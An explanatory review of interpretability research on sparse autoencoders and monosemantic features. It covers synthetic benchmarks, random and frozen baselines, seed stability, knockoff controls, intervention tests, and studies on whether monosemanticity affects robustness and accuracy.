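Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, then tested single weights. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They counted a rule as good if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else instead recovered at most 25 per cent. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of all tokens and keep working on new text.

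| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model of Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The two story models make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. A sparse model uses fewer weights for the same task, so each one tends to matter more and its effect is easier to measure. But the sparse models also did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size. The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it does, and even in the best model, 85 per cent of the remaining weights had no rule that passed.

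## Controls that separate real features from artefacts

A unit can get a high monosemanticity score without representing anything the network has learned. The score may come from the data, from the sheer number of units, or from how researchers chose the units to score. Four kinds of test rule out different errors:

- Tests with known answers use artificial activations built from a list of features, and rule out methods that cannot find features even when they exist.
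- Random baselines replace part of the method or the network with random numbers, and rule out scores that would be just as high without any learning.
- Retraining rules out units that depend on the random starting weights or on the choice of data.
- Interventions change a unit's activation and check the network's output, and rule out units that accompany a concept without affecting behaviour.

Most of the evidence so far concerns SAEs, but the same tests apply to methods without a sparsity constraint.

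### Data with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features with random directions, about 20 of which were present at a time. They trained four types of SAE (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka), each with 3,200 units and a target of 20 active units, to match the number of features and the sparsity of the data. The Matryoshka SAE is also trained to reconstruct each activation from smaller, nested subsets of its units.

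| Design | Recovered, features equally common | Recovered, many features rare |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

The three weaker designs still rebuilt about two-thirds of the variance when the features were equally common. BatchTopK did so while closely matching only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK's success shows that the task was possible, so the weaker designs did not fail for lack of information. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's hard limit on every input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

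In the second setting, the most common features appeared in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs reconstructed 71 per cent of the variance, but the features they recovered were almost all common ones. At these frequencies, the most common 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all feature activity, so an SAE can remove most of its error without recovering the rest. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found a network's rarer features.

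*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features are correlated, and many form hierarchies in which a narrow feature can appear only if its parent does. The SAEs have 4,096 units, because a real network probably has more features than any SAE has units. One score measures how closely the units' directions match the true ones. Another measures whether each unit is active exactly when its feature is present, so a "dog" unit that has the right direction but stays inactive for labradors would score lower.

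Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best of the five designs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested, despite poor reconstruction. But they came last when Korznikov and colleagues tested four designs on the same benchmark. With a target of 20 active units, their average similarity to the true directions was 0.31, compared with 0.64 for TopK, which the first study did not include. The two studies used different training settings and matched units to features differently, and either difference could have changed the ranking.

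Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested a more flexible encoder, which repeatedly picks the unit that best fits what remains of the activation. It improved reconstruction without learning the true features, apparently by exploiting interference between overlapping directions. Non-sparse methods with flexible encoders might do the same, so they need this kind of test too.

Both benchmarks assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, which is what SAEs are designed for. A non-sparse method may fail on them only because the data violate its assumptions, whereas an SAE that fails does so under favourable conditions. A fair comparison would add data that suit the other methods, such as independent factors that are always present. This would show whether a method finds features in general or only the kind it assumes.

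### SAEs with frozen random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three versions that could learn less:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, while the encoder learns when each unit should be active.
- The soft-frozen decoder may adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
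- The frozen encoder keeps its random weights, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

They scored the SAEs on reconstruction, interpretability, probing and causal editing. For interpretability, a language model used a description of a unit to predict which of 100 passages activated it, where guessing would score 0.5. Probing tested whether a simple classifier could recognise a concept, such as a profession, from the single most relevant unit. For causal editing, they transferred unit values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A perfect edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing unrelated facts, such as the language people speak in Paris.

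The closest baseline came near the trained SAE on each of the last three measures, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But these figures come from different baselines, as the results for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B show:

| Version | Variance rebuilt | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
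| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matched the trained SAEs on every measure. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 of probing and 20 of 30 of editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per version, so some of the differences that weren't significant may also be real.

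The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because its units can still learn a great deal. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within reach of any unit, but their calculation applies to exact alignment. A stricter limit of 0.95 still allows a similarity of 0.31. With that limit, probing scores fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing scores from 0.73 to 0.68.

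The frozen encoder is the better control for interpretability, because the encoder determines which inputs activate a unit. Only about 30 per cent of its units scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Training therefore improves the interpretability score, but the score does not measure whether the decoder's directions are correct.

The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. The trained SAEs scored only 0.51 in the later Gemma layer and 0.53 in Llama, so they barely edited anything there, and a baseline can easily match them.

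A large dictionary also has an advantage before any training, because probing selects the best unit from more candidates. If a concept has a direction in Gemma's activation space, the best of 73,728 random directions will have a similarity of about 0.09 to it, more than four times the typical value. A method's margin over its own random baseline is therefore more informative than its score. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are insufficient evidence of real features, and describe this as a criticism of current evaluation rather than of SAEs.

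### Scores that cannot resolve small gaps

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured how much the same SAE's scores vary when the evaluation is repeated with different random seeds. For a difference between two single results to be reliable, it must be about 0.016 for automated interpretability and 0.035 for probing with one unit. The 0.03 probing gap between the trained SAE and its closest baseline is therefore too small to trust without repeated runs.

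Training adds more variation. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs three times each and could confidently tell them apart on only seven of 34 measures.

Two tests that switch off the units most associated with a concept had a worse flaw. When they switched off 500 units, the scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one. Liu and Han used this kind of test to compare ICA with SAEs, so this is another reason to give their result on it little weight.

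### SAEs on untrained networks

Another baseline randomises the network rather than the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, automated interpretability scores were about as high for the random networks as for the trained ones. A control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared scored close to chance.

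The interpretable units found in the untrained control network probably come from the text. The network still receives the same vector every time a given word appears, so its activations differ from word to word, and most words are rare. An SAE can therefore find a unit for a single word, which is monosemantic even though the network has learned nothing.

To distinguish these units from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each unit. In trained networks, units in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while units in random networks mostly still responded to only one or a few. This measure is useful alongside an interpretability score, but it does not measure abstraction directly because a polysemantic unit also responds to many tokens.

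Some evaluations do distinguish trained networks from random ones. Automated scores did so for the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, and SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Researchers therefore need to check whether a score makes this distinction for each type of network and data.

### Training the same SAE twice

If an SAE finds features that exist in the network, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find many of them too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the units of two SAEs one to one to maximise total similarity, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. They counted a unit as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity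 of at least 0.7 in each.

By this standard, two SAEs on Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent of their roughly 33,000 units, and two on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent of their roughly 131,000. Even with nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the units in each had no match in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while more units or more active units reduced it.

A threshold of 0.7 can also count mixed units as matches. In the example of water and grass, rotating the code by 45 degrees gives axes that each have a similarity of 0.707 to one of the original axes, so the fully mixed code would count as having the same features as the monosemantic one. Paulo and Belrose found that similarities clustered at high and low values, so borderline cases may be uncommon. A stricter threshold would test this.

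Units that appeared in only one of the two SAEs were often easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of the US Supreme Court, and its description scored 0.865, but the other SAE had no similar unit. Whether an SAE finds an interpretable unit can therefore depend on the seed. Such a unit may still represent a real feature, because an SAE with too few units for all the features may find a different selection in each run.

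Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found another explanation. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how many of the other runs each unit reappeared in, where a match required only a similar decoder direction. On average, a unit reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but most units reappeared in nearly all of them or nearly none. The unstable units were active less often and tended to respond to word fragments and punctuation. Switching them off barely affected reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable units as stable ones to allow for the unstable units' lower activity.

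Yet the unstable units together covered much the same subspace in every run. The SAEs had divided that subspace along different axes, much as rotation symmetry would allow. The structure in the subspace is real, but there is no reason to single out any individual unit in it as a feature. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in synthetic data, where SAEs recovered the subspace of the true features but not the features themselves.

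A stricter sparsity rule does not necessarily make features more stable. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. But TopK had the best recovery in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data, so the two tests can rank designs differently.

### More data and different data

The amount of training data also affects which features return. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, using the same standard for shared units as Paulo and Belrose. The results for Gemma 2 2B were:

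| Training tokens | BatchTopK, shared with reference | ReLU, shared with reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller sizes, and most other scores did not improve consistently with more data. One ReLU SAE had an automated interpretability score of 0.703 after 5 million tokens and 0.712 after 500 million. The features can therefore change a lot even when the score changes little.

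These percentages may overstate the agreement between independent runs. Ghosh and colleagues list three example pairs of matched units, and in two of them the unit has the same index in both SAEs. With thousands of units, this would almost never happen by chance, so the runs probably began from the same random weights.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026) warn about this problem in *Aligned Training*, where they attribute the reported stability of another design, the archetypal SAE, to a shared starting point. Their remedy is to require the dot product of each unit's encoder and decoder directions to equal 1. This made separate runs agree more and almost eliminated dead units.

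Peng and colleagues made the test harder by training SAEs on five different kinds of text. Pairs of these SAEs shared 26 to 59 per cent of their features. For PCA, which has no sparsity constraint, the overlap was mostly zero and never above 15 per cent. This is one of the few direct comparisons of sparse and non-sparse features, and the sparse features were more consistent. But PCA finds the directions of greatest variance, which naturally change when the data do, so ICA would be a stronger baseline.

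### Controlling false discoveries

A researcher looking for units related to a concept may have thousands of candidates. Testing 32,768 unrelated units at the usual 5 per cent significance level would produce about 1,640 false discoveries. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, deals with this by using knockoffs, artificial copies of the units that act as decoys:

1. Create a knockoff for every unit, with the same correlations with the other units as the original, but no information about the label beyond what the real units provide.
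2. Train a classifier to predict the label from the units and their knockoffs together.
3. Subtract the size of each knockoff's weight from the size of its original's weight, and call the difference W.
4. Choose a threshold t and keep the units with W of at least t.

For a unit unrelated to the label, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of units with W at or below −t therefore estimates how many false discoveries lie at or above t. The rule picks the smallest t that satisfies

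(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the share of false discoveries the researcher will accept.

Enkhbayar applied this to an SAE on Pythia 70M, using positive and negative film reviews and the 512 units with the highest average activity. With q = 0.1, the method selected 129 units, of which, on average, no more than about 13 should be false discoveries. That guarantee requires knowing how the activations are distributed. Enkhbayar assumed a Gaussian, but SAE activations are never negative and often zero, so the true error rate could be higher.

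Enkhbayar describes the other 75 per cent of the units as noise or spurious correlations, but a unit can represent a real feature without predicting the label. For example, a perfect detector for water would not be expected to predict whether a review is positive. Selected units are not necessarily monosemantic either, since the highest-ranked unit was active for 74 per cent of the reviews. Knockoffs help to show which units carry information about a given label, but other tests are needed to show what the units represent and whether the network uses them.

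### Whether changing a unit changes behaviour

An SAE makes interventions simple. If a unit has activation a and decoder direction d, setting it to a new value τ means changing the network's activation vector h to

h′ = h + (τ − a)d

The rest of the network then runs as usual from h′. If the model uses a "water" unit, lowering it should make the model behave as if there were less water, without changing its other behaviour.

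*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov et al., 2026) tested whether SAE units that predict wrong answers also cause them, using eight multiple-choice datasets and two Gemma 3 models. The units contained information about errors, but many tracked superficial properties, such as the letter of the correct option or the wording of the prompt, so the researchers removed the worst of these before choosing 55 units to edit.

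As a control, they edited randomly chosen units that were also active. Edits to the chosen units at the question or the answer options changed the model's preference between the correct answer and the best wrong one by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for the random units. The random edits had more than three-quarters as large an effect, so the 0.187 figure alone is not strong evidence that the effect is specific to the chosen units.

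The edits also did not reliably improve the model. About 41,000 edits to the chosen units at these positions turned 35 wrong answers into right ones and 36 right answers into wrong ones. At the last token of the prompt, random units had a larger effect than the chosen ones. Units selected by another method, HalluSAE, moved the preference about 11 times as far there, but did not correct significantly more answers, and 95.5 per cent of them failed the check for superficial properties. A unit that predicts an error or strongly affects the output does not necessarily represent the cause of the error.

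### Units without a decoder direction

To intervene on a concept, researchers need to know what to add to the network's activations, and a detector alone does not provide this. Brzozowski and Chung note that researchers usually detect a concept with the encoder and steer with the decoder. The two directions can differ a lot when features overlap. Suppose water has the direction (1, 0) and grass has (0.6, 0.8). An encoder that detects water and ignores grass must be perpendicular to grass, so it points along (1, −0.75). Adding the decoder direction (1, 0) adds one unit of water, while adding the encoder direction adds 1.56 units of water and removes 0.94 units of grass.

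ICA and semi-NMF also provide a direction for each component, so researchers can edit these components as they would SAE units. A monosemantic neuron inside the network is even easier to test, because setting it to zero directly changes what the next layer receives. Non-linear units in a separate module, like the deeper neurons of GCFF, are difficult to test. CLIP does not use these neurons, so switching one off does not affect it, and the module has no decoder to translate the change into an embedding.

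The change to the embedding that raises the neuron's activation depends on the starting point. The neuron for mild weather described earlier is most active at a temperature of 5 and inactive below 4 and above 6. To raise its activation, the temperature represented in the embedding must increase from 4.5 but decrease from 5.5. At 10, no small change has any effect. An SAE unit, by contrast, has the same decoder direction everywhere.

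A computer could search for larger changes to the embedding that bring the neuron to its target activation and keep the other neurons constant. But many embeddings may fit, including some that no real image would produce. The neuron's activation could then indicate mild weather even though the embedding no longer represents weather in a form CLIP can use. A decoder trained afterwards could map activations back to embeddings, but if an intervention then failed, the decoder might be the cause.

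A safer method is to exchange embeddings between real images that differ mainly in the concept, such as the same lake in mild and freezing weather. If the neuron and CLIP's output both change as expected, the neuron tracks a difference that affects CLIP's output. This test is weaker than an intervention on an SAE unit because the embeddings may differ in other ways, and because it changes the concept rather than the neuron.

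### A protocol for comparing sparse and non-sparse methods

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the frozen baselines alongside any new SAE, scoring them all in the same way, repeating the runs and reading the gap on each measure separately instead of giving one pass or fail. A comparison that includes methods without a sparsity constraint needs some further steps:

1. Give every method the same activations, from the same layer and inputs. Any difference in score then comes from the method. This matters because the trained BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.72 for probing in one Gemma layer and 0.81 in another, a larger difference than that between the trained SAE and its closest baseline in the first layer.
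2. Use the same number of units and score a random sample of them. This shows whether a method finds better units or just has more chances to find a good one. Because of ICA's limit on components, an SAE compared with it on Gemma 2 2B should have only 2,304 units, even if researchers test a larger one separately.
3. Score an untrained version of each method on the trained network, and a trained version on an untrained network. The first shows what the method's training adds. The second shows whether the features depend on what the network learned or were already present in the data.
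4. For methods that use labels, such as GCFF, train another copy with the labels shuffled among the images, which keeps the structural sparsity but removes the information in the labels. If the score falls, the method depends on that information. If it does not, the grouping itself or the original embedding may be enough.
5. Score weak, medium and strong activations, and compare units that are active about equally often. This exposes units that respond to one concept only at their peak, and prevents a method from winning just because its units respond to fewer inputs. When Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random SAEs on CLIP, they looked at images from four levels of activation, and many trained units in two of the four layers were still ambiguous.
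6. Train each method several times from independent starting weights, and again on different data. This shows which units are reproducible. Non-linear units have no decoder directions to compare, so researchers can match them by how closely their activations agree on the same new inputs. They should score all methods this way, because directions and activations can give different results. Agreement is not enough on its own, because axes can be reproducible and still mix concepts, as with PCA.
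7. Intervene on units from every method, and on random active units with changes of the same size. This shows whether the chosen units affect the expected behaviour more than any other change would, and whether they leave other behaviour alone. For a non-linear unit without a decoder, exchanging embeddings between matched images is the nearest substitute, and the SAE should go through the same exchange so that both methods face the same test.

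## Effects on accuracy and robustness

Monosemantic features don't always make a network less accurate. SoLU models lost performance until LayerNorm let them superpose features again, but some toy networks became monosemantic without performing worse, and non-negative contrastive learning (NCL) performed about as well as ordinary contrastive learning. Some researchers also claim that monosemantic features make a model more robust to wrong labels and distorted inputs. The best evidence comes from image classifiers. The results for language models conflict, partly because researchers measured different things.

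### Wrong labels and distorted images

In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared three sets of features on ImageNet-100. One set came from ordinary contrastive training, one from NCL, and one from a TopK SAE added to the ordinary network, with 256 of the SAE's 2,048 units active at a time. They froze the features, changed a share of the training labels to random wrong ones, and trained a linear classifier on each set. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

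| Wrong training labels | Ordinary | SAE | NCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 66.8% | 66.1% | 66.8% |
| 30% | 60.1% | 60.7% | 63.8% |
| 60% | 54.9% | 58.6% | 60.8% |
| 90% | 34.5% | 45.7% | 48.1% |

The study's opening chart gives almost the same figures for the last row: 34.4, 45.9 and 48.1 per cent. On CIFAR-100, NCL was 1.8 points behind with correct labels. When 90 per cent of the labels were wrong, NCL was 9.6 points ahead, while the SAE gained only 2.6 points.

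The three kinds of features differed less in accuracy on distorted images. With strong Gaussian noise added to the test images, accuracy was 28.7 per cent for ordinary features, 30.6 for the SAE and 33.3 for NCL. On sketches of the same classes, the figures were 23.5, 24.4 and 25.2 per cent.

Even the most robust features were far from monosemantic. Average class purity was 12.3 per cent for NCL, 7.2 per cent for the SAE and 1.0 per cent for ordinary features. The three methods rank in the same order on purity and robustness, but the purer features are also sparser. Testing an untrained SAE with 256 active units would help show whether sparsity alone produces the gain.

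Non-negative features also helped when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on a tenth of the labelled images. Test accuracy rose from 49.2 to 52.9 per cent, while training accuracy fell from 88.5 to 83.6 per cent. The non-negativity constraint therefore reduced overfitting, as many forms of regularisation do.

Their evidence from a language model is weaker. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on film reviews with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, and separately with a sparse version of LoRA. An automated score for unsafe answers, where lower is better, rose from 4.83 to 7.90 with ordinary LoRA but fell to 3.53 with the sparse version. When they fine-tuned on general instructions instead, the two versions scored almost the same. The only measure of monosemanticity was the share of activations equal to zero, so this experiment tests sparsity rather than monosemanticity.

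### Why wrong labels might do less damage

Zhang and colleagues argue that monosemantic features separate the classes better, so a classifier is less likely to fit the noise. Suppose 100 images activate a unit, all of them show boathouses, and 90 per cent of the labels are wrong. About ten images are still labelled "boathouse", while each of the other 99 classes gets about one label, so the unit's link to boathouses is still clear. If the 100 images came equally from ten classes, each of those classes would get about two labels, which is much harder to distinguish from noise.

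The measurements fit this account. In the classifier trained with 90 per cent wrong labels, boathouses had the highest accuracy, and the classifier relied on a feature whose top images all showed boathouses. Jeans had the lowest accuracy, and for them it relied on a mixed feature. The strongest feature had a purity of 22.5 per cent for correctly classified images and 14.9 per cent for misclassified ones. But a class that is easy to recognise may produce both pure features and correct answers, so this correlation does not show that purity caused the accuracy.

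They also offer a mathematical explanation, which is less convincing. Two concepts have strengths x₁ and x₂, and the task is to tell whether x₁ is greater. A network with one neuron can represent only the first concept, x₁, or superpose the two as x₁ − x₂. Zhang and colleagues measure how well a neuron separates the two answers by

J = |μ₁ − μ₀| / (σ₀σ₁)

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the neuron's average activations for the two answers and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations. With correct labels, the mixed neuron scores 10.2 and the monosemantic one 6.2. The mixed neuron's score falls faster as labels become noisier, and is lower once a quarter of them are wrong.

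This result depends on the scale of the activations. Halving a neuron's activations doubles J, although a linear classifier could undo the change by doubling one weight. If the difference in the numerator is squared, scale no longer matters, and the mixed neuron scores higher at every noise level below 50 per cent. This is expected because x₁ − x₂ is positive exactly when x₁ is greater than x₂, while a classifier using x₁ alone can be right at most 77 per cent of the time.

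A simulation with 40 concepts and 20 dimensions supports their account better. The task was to name the strongest concept. With correct labels, a network with superposition was right 58 per cent of the time, and a network that represented only half of the concepts was right 50 per cent of the time. With 90 per cent of the labels wrong, the network with superposition was right 26 per cent of the time and the other network 31 per cent.

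### A broader test on language models

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found no such advantage in language models. They collected 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They compared SAE-based classifiers, which used the 16 or 128 units whose average activation differed most between the two classes, with five standard methods applied to the original activations.

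For most conditions, they tested whether adding the SAE as an option alongside the five standard methods improved results. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on test data. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly. Adding the SAE brought no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce or one class was rare.

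In a direct comparison on label noise, a 128-unit SAE classifier did worse on average than logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. It also often did worse when the test data differed from the training data, such as translated text or examples with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. In a task about recognising the phrase "living room", one of the eight SAE units with the largest difference was described as representing materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant unit improved the results on translated text.

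The two studies don't directly contradict each other. With two classes, labels carry no information once half of them are wrong, but with 100 classes and 90 per cent wrong labels, the right label is still about 11 times as common as any particular wrong one. Kantamneni and colleagues also tuned the regularisation of their standard methods. If Zhang and colleagues had done the same for ordinary features, the gap on ImageNet-100 might have been smaller.

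### Inhibiting monosemantic neurons

Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), a different group from the developers of NCL, propose in *Learning from Emergence* that monosemantic neurons limit the performance of large models. They suggest that larger networks have fewer such neurons, that this partly explains why larger networks perform better, and that inhibiting these neurons during training should therefore help.

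Part of their evidence comes from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), in which Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to particular features in Pythia models. Switching off one neuron for French raised the loss on French text by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion. However, the larger model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with 12,000 in the smaller one, so other neurons may also detect French, and each could still be monosemantic. Gurnee and colleagues also found that larger models represent features with fewer neurons on average, and that some features get a dedicated neuron only in larger models. These results therefore don't clearly support the hypothesis.

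To find monosemantic neurons without labels, *Learning from Emergence* scores how unusual an activation z is for its neuron:

φ = (z − z̄)² / S²

where z̄ is the neuron's average activation so far and S² is its variance. For the neurons with the highest scores, the method passes on the average instead of the actual activation, so later layers must get the information elsewhere. Suppose a "cat" neuron averages 1 but has activation 7 for a cat. The next layer receives 1, and training would normally respond by raising the neuron's activation, say to 8. The method reverses the sign of the gradient, so the activation falls to 6 instead.

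The improvements were small. On GLUE, a set of language tasks, the average score of the language model BERT rose from 79.6 to 80.2, or to 80.5 with tuned settings. One test of grammatical judgement accounted for more than 40 per cent of the tuned gain. The ImageNet accuracy of three image models rose by at most 0.3 points.

It is also doubtful that lower monosemanticity caused these gains. Wang and colleagues tried a simpler version without the reversed gradient. This version raised φ in the one image model where they measured it, but its accuracy was within 0.1 points of the main method's default version in all three image models.

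A follow-up, *Learning Towards Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2025), applied the idea to the initial training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It added a penalty on the most unusual 2 per cent of activations in two middle layers. Because of limited computing power, training lasted only a tenth as long as it did for the original models.

| Zero-shot accuracy, 2.8 billion parameters | Ordinary | Inhibited |
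|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 79.1% | 81.5% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 67.7% | 68.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (hard science questions) | 22.5% | 23.0% |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 52.2% | 50.4% |

The ARC-Challenge scores are below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers, so they are weak evidence about reasoning. Another table in the study lists the ordinary model at 23.0 per cent too, which would remove the difference. On ARC-Easy, inhibition lowered accuracy in five of six comparisons. Wang and colleagues suggest that monosemantic neurons work like memorisation, which helps with easy questions and hurts with hard ones. That is possible, but the scores on the hard questions are too close to chance to establish it.

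### Encouraging decorrelated features

In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) reach the opposite conclusion. They first checked whether monosemanticity changes consistently with model size, using a measure from Gurnee and colleagues based on each neuron's bias and the size of its input weights. By this measure, a 410-million-parameter Pythia model was more monosemantic than a 6.9-billion-parameter one, but a 1-billion-parameter model was less monosemantic than a 1.4-billion-parameter one. GPT-2 models showed no consistent trend either. They argue that such comparisons are unreliable because models also differ in their training.

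They therefore studied changes within a model during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. As a stand-in for monosemanticity they used feature decorrelation, defined as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the activations for two different inputs. DPO increased it. They then added a term to the DPO loss that increases it further:

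‖zzᵀ − I‖²

Each entry of zzᵀ is the similarity between two activations, scaled so that every activation has a similarity of 1 with itself. The penalty is zero when all the other similarities are zero.

This method, DecPO, beat DPO in all nine combinations of three Llama models and three datasets. GPT-3.5 judged whether the answers met the criteria. The scores on the toxicity dataset were:

| Model | DPO | DPO with L1 penalty | DecPO |
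|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44% | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 30% | 28% | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 56% | 58% | 57% |

The judge also marked down excessive caution, so a higher score doesn't simply mean less toxic text. Performance depended strongly on which layer received the penalty. Yan and colleagues attribute the gains to reduced overfitting. They argue that DPO can exploit superficial differences between answers when data are scarce, and that decorrelation encourages more varied features. This explanation doesn't require any neuron to have a single meaning.

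### Whether the two sides measure the same thing

The score φ mainly measures how rare an activation is. If a neuron has activation 1 for a share p of inputs and 0 otherwise, its score when active is (1 − p)/p. A neuron that detects one concept present in 1 per cent of inputs scores 99, and so does a neuron that detects two unrelated concepts each present in 0.5 per cent. A perfect detector for water scores only 1 if water appears in half of the images.

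*Learning Towards Emergence* shows in tests that known monosemantic neurons have high scores when their feature is present. It also reports that scores for nine languages fall as models grow. But Gurnee and colleagues observed that larger models can split a broad feature into narrower ones. A neuron for French verbs would have a lower average score over French text than a neuron for French in general, even if both were equally monosemantic.

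Decorrelation has a different weakness. Rotation doesn't change it, so the original and rotated codes for water and grass are equally decorrelated. Yan and colleagues justify the measure with a linear model in which uncorrelated features don't overlap. Having no overlap rules out superposition but doesn't align features with neurons.

As further support, they report that DecPO increases the variance across the numbers in an activation vector, which they interpret as sparsity. But a vector can have higher variance without being sparser. For example, (1, −1, 1, −1) has a higher variance than (2, 0, 0, 0), though both have the same length and only the second is sparse.

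The same change to a network can fit both sides' claims, because it can make the network less monosemantic as measured by φ but not as measured by decorrelation. Suppose four concepts are equally common and never occur together, and each has its own neuron. Each neuron's φ is 3 when it is active, and the decorrelation between any two concepts is 1. Rotating the first two neurons by 45 degrees, and the other two in the same way, lowers the highest φ to 2 but leaves decorrelation at 1.

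The two sets of results can both be correct, because discouraging unusual activations might help a network in one setting and making its activations more varied might help in another. Neither experiment directly tests whether performance improves when more neurons respond to a single concept.

### Splitting neurons without changing the network

Explaining a neuron more clearly need not change the network's predictions at all. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, split a polysemantic neuron into subunits that always add up to the original:

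1. Find the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. For each of these inputs, calculate how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed, and group inputs with similar patterns of contributions. Each group should correspond to one concept.
3. Create a subunit for each group. A weight that matters mainly for one group goes to that group's subunit, and the subunits share the others equally.
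4. Add the subunits together before the activation function, and pass the sum to the rest of the network.

Suppose a neuron computes 2q₁ + 2q₂ + q₃, where q₁ is active for water, q₂ for grass and q₃ for both. DUNE could split it into 2q₁ + ½q₃ and 2q₂ + ½q₃. If all active inputs equal 1, the original neuron's value is 3 for either concept. The first subunit's value is 2.5 for water and 0.5 for grass, and the second's is 0.5 for water and 2.5 for grass.

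Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with other methods on the image model DINOv2, measuring coherence and prediction. Coherence is the similarity of the 100 images that most activate a unit. Prediction is how well a single concept predicts the unit's activation over its whole range. Higher scores are better on both measures.

| Method | Coherence | Prediction | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
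| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| Semi-NMF | 51.2 | 25.7 | 78.3% |
| TopK SAE | 47.6 | 26.7 | 82.2% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |

Semi-NMF came first and DUNE second when three vision-language models judged which units had more coherent images. DUNE also has an advantage over the SAEs because it uses the layer's 3,072 inputs, while they use only its 768 outputs. But a transcoder with the same inputs scored much lower than DUNE on coherence and prediction.

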